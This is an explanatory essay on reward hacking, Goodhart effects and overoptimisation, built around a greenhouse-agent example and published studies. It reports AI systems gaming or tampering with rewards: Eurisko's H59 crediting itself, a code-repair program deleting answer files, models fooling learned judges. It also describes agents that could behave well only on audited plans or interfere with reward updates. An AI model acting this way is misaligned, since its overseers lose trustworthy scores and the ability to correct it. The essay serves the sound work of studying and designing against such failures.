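Narrow tasks are easier to contain. A perfect player of ordinary tic-tac-toe can do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough to search completely. Arbital adds that this holds only if the program is confined to the game. A program that could use its circuits as a radio transmitter and bribe a bystander to attack its opponent would have many more options than the rules provide.

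### Predicting the result without the moves

People can sometimes predict the result of a system's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict every move, but they knew it would try to win and could expect it to beat a clearly weaker player.

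The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. Your forecast for each move is the same for both players, but your forecast for the game is very different. If you give a total of 5% to moves that lose immediately in each position, RandomBlue has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of avoiding them all for 40 moves. A move you thought was bad probably is bad if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have reason to suspect that you misjudged the position.

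By the same reasoning, the greenhouse owners can predict that a much better agent will get a higher count, but not that the harvest will improve. Deep Blue was built to pursue the result its programmers wanted in chess. But when the reward is a poor proxy, people can predict the number the system maximises far better than the things they care about.

Yampolskiy argues that the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person, are unpredictable in principle. He reasons that if a person could accurately predict them, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

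The proof shows at most that no unaided person can predict all of the system's decisions. People can still predict many of them. For example, a brilliant chess player usually recaptures a queen, just as a beginner would. A person could also predict what a program will do by running an exact copy of it on the same inputs, without becoming any smarter, because the copy does the computation. Yampolskiy notes that unpredictability in his sense still allows statistical predictions that are better than chance.

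Yampolskiy goes on to conclude that completely safe AI will always be impossible, though people can still make AI safer. That does not follow from the proof. The owners may not be able to predict any morning's heating, but if the heater cannot warm the air above 30°C, they know that no sequence of settings will cook the plants. He also cites Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But people can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it to be easy to check.

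His paper includes two replies of this kind to the idea that superintelligence would make the future unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people could infer a good deal about the world a superintelligence would produce from the values of its builders. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that people can at least use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. A reviewer also most needs to know what results to expect and what can be ruled out.

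### Recorded cases

Douglas Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* described a program he had built at Stanford University that invented its own rules of thumb. Eurisko gave each rule a "worth" of up to 1,000 and relied more on the rules that led to valuable discoveries. One of its first new rules, H59, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made the rule so good. After watching it closely, he found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

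H59 was an example of reward tampering, because it changed the record from which Eurisko calculated worth. Lenat had difficulty stopping this because the rules could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rules could not change it. The tampering required no understanding, because Eurisko produced many altered rules and its scoring system kept one that happened to collect credit.

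Eurisko also found loopholes that Lenat wanted. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that it designed the fleet that won the 1981 national championship of Traveller, a war game in space with hundreds of pages of rules. Most players built about 20 agile ships with big guns. After simulating about 10,000 battles, Eurisko used 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. Lenat removed mistakes each morning and gave himself 60% of the credit.

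Eurisko exploited a loophole in the rule for crew losses. A hit cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 370 people was left with 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that they still had enough crew after the first hit. Lenat thought that the program's lack of common sense helped, because human players copied what works in real navies. The same lack of common sense produced H59, and such results were welcome only when the score matched what Lenat wanted. Other people can now study how the program worked. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reported finding its code in a public archive after a conversation in November 2023.

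The tic-tac-toe case in Lehman and colleagues' collection comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students wrote programs to compete at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm. It could output very large coordinates, and the algorithm favoured networks that opened with a very distant move. Opposing programs ran out of memory trying to expand their boards to include the move, so they crashed and forfeited the match.

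The network had no knowledge of memory or crashing. It was probably worse at ordinary play than a competent student, but it surprised everyone. This supports Arbital's observation that a system can be unpredictable without being more intelligent than people. The trick is easy to understand afterwards, so it belongs to the weaker kind. It also shows that the options in M come from the software that runs the game as well as from the rules. In another case, a program for repairing faulty code earned a perfect score by deleting the files that contained the correct answers. The grader compared its output with files that no longer existed, and gave full marks to the rival programs as well.

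Lehman and colleagues selected 32 such stories from 90 that researchers sent in. Some describe good surprises, including solutions that worked better than anyone expected. Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was easy to foresee. A reader who finds the tic-tac-toe trick obvious could check for this bias by trying to predict the next trick.

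### What a catalogue of failures can show

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps the best-known catalogue of such behaviour. In her post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she explains that she gathered the examples from several existing lists, including clear hacks but leaving out solutions that are merely poor.

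The catalogue shows that machines find such strategies in many kinds of task, but not how often, because it doesn't count the projects in which nothing went wrong. A hundred entries could come from 200 projects, a failure rate of 50%, or from 100,000, a rate of 0.1%. People are also more likely to report a funny failure than a dull one, which makes dull failures look rarer than they are.

The catalogue is missing tricks that nobody noticed too, so the true rate could also be higher than it suggests. Somebody had to understand each trick well enough to describe it, so a strategy of the stronger kind can appear only after people have learned why it works. A shortage of these entries is therefore weak evidence that such strategies are rare. The catalogue is most useful to designers as a source of ideas.

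### Searching a reward step by step

The following procedure begins with Steven Byrnes's "ruthlessly maximise" exercise:

1. Write down what the code actually measures, with "ruthlessly maximise" in front.
2. Trace the signal from the system's actions to the reward, and ask at every stage what else could produce the same signal.
3. List what the designers care about that the reward leaves out, and ask whether giving up each item would raise the reward.
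4. Go through every action the system can take, including uses that nobody intended.
5. Take cases from Krakovna's catalogue and look for an equivalent in this design.
6. Estimate the reward and the real benefit of every strategy found. If one earns more than the intended behaviour and serves the designers worse, change the design and go back to step 1.

For the greenhouse, step 1 gives "ruthlessly maximise the number of red circles that the software finds in each noon picture, added up over the season", which no longer mentions tomatoes. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the arm can reach the lens and that the software reports 9,999 when it fails.

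| Strategy | Found at step | Weekly count | What the owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick fruit when it is ripe | Intended | 100 | A good harvest |
| Leave ripe fruit hanging | 3 (freshness) | 400 | Overripe fruit |
| Hold up a photograph of 300 tomatoes | 2 | 2,100 | Whatever happens to grow |
| Grow fruit as small as the software will count | 3 (size) | 4,200 | Fruit too small to sell |
| Hold up a sheet with 5,000 red dots | 1 | 35,000 | Whatever happens to grow |
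| Hold up so many dots that the software fails | 5 (tic-tac-toe) | 69,993 | Whatever happens to grow |

The owners might respond by rejecting any count above 600, the most that the real plants could produce. The agent's best plan is then a sheet with exactly 600 dots, which earns 4,200 a week and looks less suspicious than before. Moving the camera out of the arm's reach works better, because it removes all three strategies that put something in front of the lens. Tiny fruit still earns 4,200, so the owners also have to change what they reward. If they reward weight, they need to search again, and should find the strategy of hiding soft fruit at the bottom of the crates.

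Designers can search for these strategies by training an optimiser in a simulator and watching what the highest scorers do. Krcah could not have told from the scores alone that his creatures were falling over. Designers should be especially suspicious of early success. In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design brakes for aircraft landing on a ship, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. These solutions applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and sometimes recorded it as zero, which it scored as a gentle landing.

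### Where the search stops being reliable

If a system has few enough actions that its designers can test every combination, they can find every high-reward strategy. When there are too many combinations to test, finding no bad strategies doesn't show that none exist. *Edge instantiation* calls the attempt to picture every strategy "exceptionally untrustworthy" for advanced systems, because such systems search more options than people do.

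Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many strategies they both missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 bad strategies, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's strategies, so if it also found half of all the strategies that exist, there are about 20. The teams have listed 16 between them, so they have missed about 4. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that every strategy is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. People tend to overlook the same strange options, and neither team would list the strategies that people cannot imagine.

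A simulator has a similar weakness, because it contains only what its builders put into it. If it calculates the reward from the simulated plants without simulating the camera, holding up a photograph will earn nothing there and the optimiser will never learn to do it. To expose these tricks, the simulator would need to include the lens, the picture and the real counting software.

The result of a search also goes out of date when the system gains new options. Arbital uses the term *context disaster* for a system that behaves well while its options are limited and badly once they expand. If the owners later connect the greenhouse agent to the internet so it can check the weather, it may also be able to order red plastic balls, which it couldn't do when the design was reviewed.

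## Calculating when more optimisation does harm

Designers can't list every bad strategy, but they can estimate how likely a harder search is to pick one if they know how the reward's errors behave. The usual rule of thumb is *Goodhart's law*: a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics. The law gives no threshold, so designers can't use it to tell a reward that stays reliable in a search of a million plans from one that fails at a hundred.

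### A normally distributed error

*Best-of-n* selection generates n candidates, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the greenhouse agent does this with plans for a whole season. V is how good a plan's harvest really is, X is the error in the reward, and the reward is

U = V + X

Suppose also that V and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Plans picked at random then have an average V of 0.

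The highest of 100 standard normal values averages about 2.5. U has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winning plan's U averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of that is real. With both averages at zero, it is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Here the variances are equal, so V is half of U, or about 1.8. If the owners could see V and choose by it, they would get 2.5, so choosing by the reward loses them 29% of the possible improvement. Their plan is still better than about 96% of plans.

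The loss stays at 29% however many plans the agent compares, so V keeps rising with n. A noisier error shrinks the gain but doesn't reverse it. If X had a standard deviation of 3, the best of 100 plans would have a V of about 0.8, and the best of a million would have a higher V.

### A heavy-tailed error

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, errors drawn from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom exceed 10 about once in a thousand draws, 100 once in a million and 1,000 once in a billion. A standard normal error exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. Counting software that occasionally mistakes a speckled pattern for 500 tomatoes has errors more like the heavy-tailed kind.

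The table compares the two errors, with V still standard normal:

| Plans compared | U, normal error | V, normal error | U, heavy-tailed error | V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 30 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 140 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, V peaks at about 0.9 when the agent compares roughly 20 plans. After that, the reward climbs faster and faster while the harvest falls back towards that of a random plan.

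The reason is that a high U can come from a high V, a large error, or both. With normal errors, a U of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from a V of 2 and an error of 2 as from a V of 0 and an error of 4, so high scorers tend to be good plans. With the heavy-tailed error, a U of 100 could come from a V of 0 and an error of 100, or from a V of 5 and an error of 95. An error of 95 is only about 1.2 times as likely as an error of 100, but a V of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a V of 0. Nearly every plan that scores 100 therefore has an ordinary V and an enormous error.

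The heavy-tailed error also has a larger variance, 3 instead of 1, but this doesn't cause the collapse. With a normal error of variance 3, V would still reach 2.4 for the best of a million.

The effect of optimisation also depends on the tail of V. If a few plans are far better than the rest, selection can find them despite large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

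### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers who train language models on a learned reward often try to limit such errors by keeping the trained model close to the original. They measure the distance with *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. They subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward as a penalty.

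Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this cannot be relied on when the reward is heavy-tailed. If the original policy's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the limit. The proof constructs a policy that behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally does something with an extreme reward. With the heavy-tailed error from the table, three such policies would look like this:

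| Reward for the trick | How often the original policy does it | How often the new policy does it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| Over 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

All three tricks raise the average reward by at least 10, and the most extreme one requires the least KL divergence. If the reward were standard normal, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

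V barely changes under these policies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that a policy within a KL divergence of K can raise a normally distributed V by at most √(2K) standard deviations. This maximum is 0.55 standard deviations for the first policy and 0.02 for the last. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for this result, in which the reward grows without limit while the outcome is no better than without optimisation.

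The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. The result also depends on how heavy the error's tail is. If the error and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that V grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

They tested two openly available reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. Most of the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards, but the best one they found was too improbable, and its reward too low, to exploit in this way. Since there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, they could not rule out a heavy tail somewhere. They warned that later rewards might behave differently, because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities such as financial returns.

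Even when the error has a light tail, V can stop improving if the error depends on V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal. Plans with a V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. The error averages zero at every level of V, but a U of 6 is about 300,000 times as likely to come from a mediocre plan with a large error as from a plan whose V is 6. Kwa and colleagues state that the selected plan's V tends to 0 under extreme selection. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range, but either way V stops improving while the reward keeps rising. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why researchers had measured a decline in true quality even though reward models seemed to be light-tailed.

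### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took those measurements in 2022, using GPT-3 models, and called the decline *overoptimisation*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true value. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores.

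The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method, and larger proxies had a smaller b. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so nobody has to measure it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first curve gives:

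| Best of | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. Comparing 22,000 answers would give no better result than comparing six.

The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak than the best-of-n curve does. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the value of d at its peak, whatever the constants. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

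Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. But n = 60,000 corresponds to a d of about 3.2, so the return to zero in the table is an extrapolation.

They attribute a mainly to *regressional* Goodhart, the loss from noise in the first calculation, and b mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

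The larger of two language models gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons should help more. If the distance d is split equally into k rounds and the constants stay the same, the formula predicts an extra reward of b·d·log k, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

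### How well the curves have held up

The reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the formula's exact form is less certain than the rise and fall it describes.

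*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that true reward under best-of-n follows one of four patterns as n increases: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. If this always held, a designer could find the best n by testing a few values.

The theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose a plan is worth 1 if its reward is in the top 10% and 0 otherwise, except that plans between the top 0.1% and the top 0.001% are tricks that are also worth 0. On average, the best of 100 plans is then worth 0.91, the best of 10,000 is worth 0.10 and the best of a million is worth 1. The curve does change direction at most once if true value changes direction at most once as the reward rises, so a designer who relies on the theorem needs evidence that true value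 behaves this way.

Aouad and colleagues examined how the peak depends on the amount of data, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe neatly. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise the peak by only 40%. A formula using log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but √(log M) fitted better for the larger ones.

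Their theory also suggests how far to optimise. The KL limit should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n, the number of candidates n can grow with M. Their upper and lower bounds allow growth anywhere between √M and M, so someone with 100 times the data could use 10 to 100 times as many candidates.

The initial rise doesn't always happen. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models to solve school mathematics problems, with another language model as the learned judge. The judge saw only the problem and the solution, not the correct answer. With one judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model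 improved by about five percentage points, so the judge's reward had been limiting its improvement. The smaller model made no clear progress with either reward. Better judges were fooled less, but accuracy stayed flat even with the strongest one.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can be misleading, so judges should be tested while a model is optimising against them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that learned judges would prefer. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, the writing model reached a higher peak gold rating when trained with a judge that answered immediately. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writing model's gold rating reached 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a model trained with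 an untuned version of the same judge. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause.

In all of these story and reward-model experiments, another learned model stands in for human values. The curves therefore don't measure the difference between the gold model and what people want, and true quality could peak earlier than the curves indicate.

### Rewards that leave something out

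The calculations so far treat the reward as the intended goal plus an error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, instead study a reward that correctly measures some of the things people value and ignores the rest. Optimising such a reward can push V below its starting point, because the agent has a reason to sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out.

Suppose the greenhouse arm splits a ten-hour workday between tending fruit and checking for disease. The owners' value is log(tending hours) + log(checking hours), so each extra hour on one task is worth less than the last. The reward depends only on tending.

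| Hours tending | Hours checking | Value to owners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |

As the agent moves more time to tending, the first three hours help the owners, the next three cancel that gain, and the last few minutes do the most damage.

The theorem holds under several conditions. People value a number of attributes, and more of each is always better. A shared limit, such as working hours, means that raising one attribute eventually lowers another. The reward covers only some of the attributes and always rises with them, and the agent eventually pushes the reward as high as it can go. For any level of value u, the possible states worth at least u must also form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can be extremely high or low in any of those states.

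If all these conditions hold and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually brings the value of the result down to or below any level you name. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete reward can be maximised in a way that avoids this outcome. The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, or because each further gain takes more resources. If an hour of tending were always worth three hours of checking, moving more time to tending would always help.

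Designers could use the condition about falling far enough to limit the harm. If a separate controller guaranteed one hour of checking a day, the agent could never push the owners' value below 2.2. Holding every omitted attribute constant would make any gain in a suitable reward a real gain for the owners, but the designers would have to know what those attributes were.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that updating the reward can keep optimisation useful. The owners reward the attribute that currently matters most at the margin, which is tending until it reaches five hours, and then change the reward or stop the agent. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the owners to respond. The agent must also not interfere with the updates, and the complaint about soft fruit gave the greenhouse agent a reason to interfere.

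### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe no matter how the optimiser works. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order to the owner.

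That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. If the agent can use any random mixture of actions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies the same. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. But if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs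 from the true reward.

The definition is deliberately strict. A proxy fails if it misranks a single pair of policies, even two terrible ones that no optimiser would choose, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving test, in which a proxy fails only if optimising it leaves the true reward below that of the policy people started with. The heavy-tailed example passes this test because V only falls back towards zero. The greenhouse arm fails if it starts with two hours of tending and ends with nine.

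### Checking a particular design

The most useful guarantee for a designer is a limit on the size of the error. If the reward is never wrong by more than δ in either direction, the plan with the highest reward has a V at most 2δ below the best available, because its reward can be at most δ too high and the best plan's reward at most δ too low. This holds at any level of optimisation, even if the error depends on V. For example, if a packing scale were always accurate to within 1 kg, the plan chosen by its reading would fall at most 2 kg short of the best. The guarantee covers only what the scale measures, and the limit has to hold for every plan the agent could choose, including one in which the arm leans on the scale.

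Without such a limit, designers can estimate the tail by measuring the true value of a sample of plans and checking the largest errors. If errors are normally distributed, going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the largest error from about 2.5 standard deviations to 3.9. With the heavy-tailed error used above, it typically grows from about 5 to about 25. If the largest error keeps multiplying as the sample grows, more optimisation is dangerous. Capping the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues note that it also hides real differences. For example, a share-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

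A sample can miss tricks that are rare relative to its size. If 1,000 audited plans contain no tricks, designers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 plans are tricks. A search of 10,000 plans could still include up to about 30 tricks and would probably choose one.

The designers could check more directly by having the agent choose the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 plans many times, carrying out or carefully simulating the winners, and measuring the harvests. In the example with normal errors, testing about 30 winners at each level would usually be enough to see V rise from 1.8 to 2.3. If V stops rising while U keeps rising, the designers have found roughly where to stop. Reviewers can also use a mathematical stopping rule from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which needs an upper bound on how far the true reward differs from the proxy, measured as an angle.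 Stopping early can mean giving up some true reward, though.

The audits should cover everything the owners value, including what the reward leaves out. If sacrificing something the reward leaves out would raise the reward, the designers need to know how low it can go. If the agent can choose only from a short list of policies, the designers can compare every pair, which for 20 policies means 190 comparisons.

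The owners should repeat the audits after changing the model or the method. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a medium-sized model overoptimised severely in training at KL divergences that caused no immediate collapse in a smaller model or a larger one. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models could not do. If such a system could tell which plans the owners would audit, it could behave well in those and manipulate the proxy in the others.

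## Testing whether a trained system pursues reward

The perfect maximiser in the earlier calculations chose every action for the reward it would bring. A trained neural network may choose its actions in another way, even after extensive training on reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), and it is the strongest objection to the claim that powerful learners will earn reward in ways people cannot imagine.

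### Reward as a training signal

Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each action changes the network by

change = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction

After the network acts, a calculation outside it finds which changes to its numbers would make that action more likely in that situation. Reward determines only how large the changes are and whether they are applied or reversed. If the greenhouse agent waters at dawn and a high count follows, training makes dawn watering more likely. The training rule does not require the network to predict the count or to prefer a high one.

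As with language models trained on checkable tasks, the rule can strengthen only what the agent already does. If the arm never held a photograph in front of the lens during training, no update made that more likely. A network that understood the camera could work out the trick without having tried it, but would use it only if it already chose actions for their effect on the count.

Training can produce that kind of network too. A network that predicts the count and does whatever raises it will get high reward, so the same rule will strengthen it. Turner's objection therefore shows only that training on reward might not produce a reward-seeker. The objection is also weaker against designs like MuZero, whose code compares plans by their predicted reward.

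*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both habits earn the same reward until somebody moves the coin, so nobody could tell from the training scores which one the agent had learned. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended goal in other situations. The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, so a correct reward does not prevent it.

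Steven Byrnes accepts that a trained agent may pursue reward imperfectly, but replies that this is no reason to expect it to care about people. If the greenhouse agent doesn't aim at the count, it may have learned to keep the picture red or the bench crowded, and neither goal is closer to a good harvest than the count is. For it to aim at the harvest, something in its training would have to favour that over every other habit that earns the same count. Imitating human text might do this for a language model, but an agent that learns from reward alone has nothing comparable in its training.

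Turner's objection changes what a reviewer can predict. The "ruthlessly maximise" exercise works for a reward-seeker because the reward is written down. It is much less useful for an agent that has learned an unknown substitute, since nobody knows which goal to imagine it maximising. Reviewers therefore need a way to find out whether a system seeks reward or a substitute.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

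When the grader rewards what the designers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that shares the designers' aim. To tell them apart, a tester has to make what the grader rewards conflict with what everyone else wants. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a way to do this (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, treats a model as more reward-seeking the more its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

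The obvious test is to tell the model what the grader rewards, and this sometimes works. Researchers asked a late-training version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number, and included a stray description of a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a conflict as a test. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, did so and wrote code in the style the user preferred. A model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

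The researchers therefore gave the tested model the beliefs through further training. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, as though some claim about the grader were true. The tested model then learned to predict these documents. They described what each party preferred but not how any AI model behaved, so the tested model had no behaviour to copy.

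Planting one belief in a model is not enough to test whether it pursues reward. If the model learns that the grader prefers a certain code style and adopts it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. In an early experiment, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning from the documents that EU law required a certain style, the model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, so it adopted the style.

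The solution was to train two copies of the model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers a feature f and another party, such as the user, prefers its opposite. In the other copy, the two preferences are swapped. If R is the share of outputs that have the feature, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, user wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, user wants f)

Suppose a language model ran the greenhouse and the feature was watering at dawn instead of dusk. Copy A believes that the grader rewards dawn and the owners prefer dusk, and copy B believes the reverse. With invented figures, the test would give:

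| What the model does | Dawn watering, copy A | Dawn watering, copy B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Always follows the owners | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Waters at dawn out of habit | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Follows each party half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Turner's objection describes the model with a habit, which waters the same way whatever it believes about the grader. But a gap of zero does not prove that a model is like this, because a model with equally divided aims would also have a gap of zero.

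The gap in percentage points has a drawback. A model that already shows a feature in 98% of its outputs has little room to move, however closely it follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore usually report the gap in log-odds:

log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the two rates in the previous formula. An eight-point rise from 46% to 54% multiplies the odds by 1.4, while one from 1% to 9% multiplies them by nearly 10.

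### The trend over a training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that aimed only to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The features were three coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. Testing every pair of parties on every feature in both directions meant training 36 copies of each checkpoint.

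Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clearest on short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise. It was smaller on two other sets of tasks, where it was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs of parties.

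The other gaps stayed fairly flat, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. But a later checkpoint might learn the documents' contents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often. Either change could magnify an initial leaning towards the grader. The researchers examined these and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

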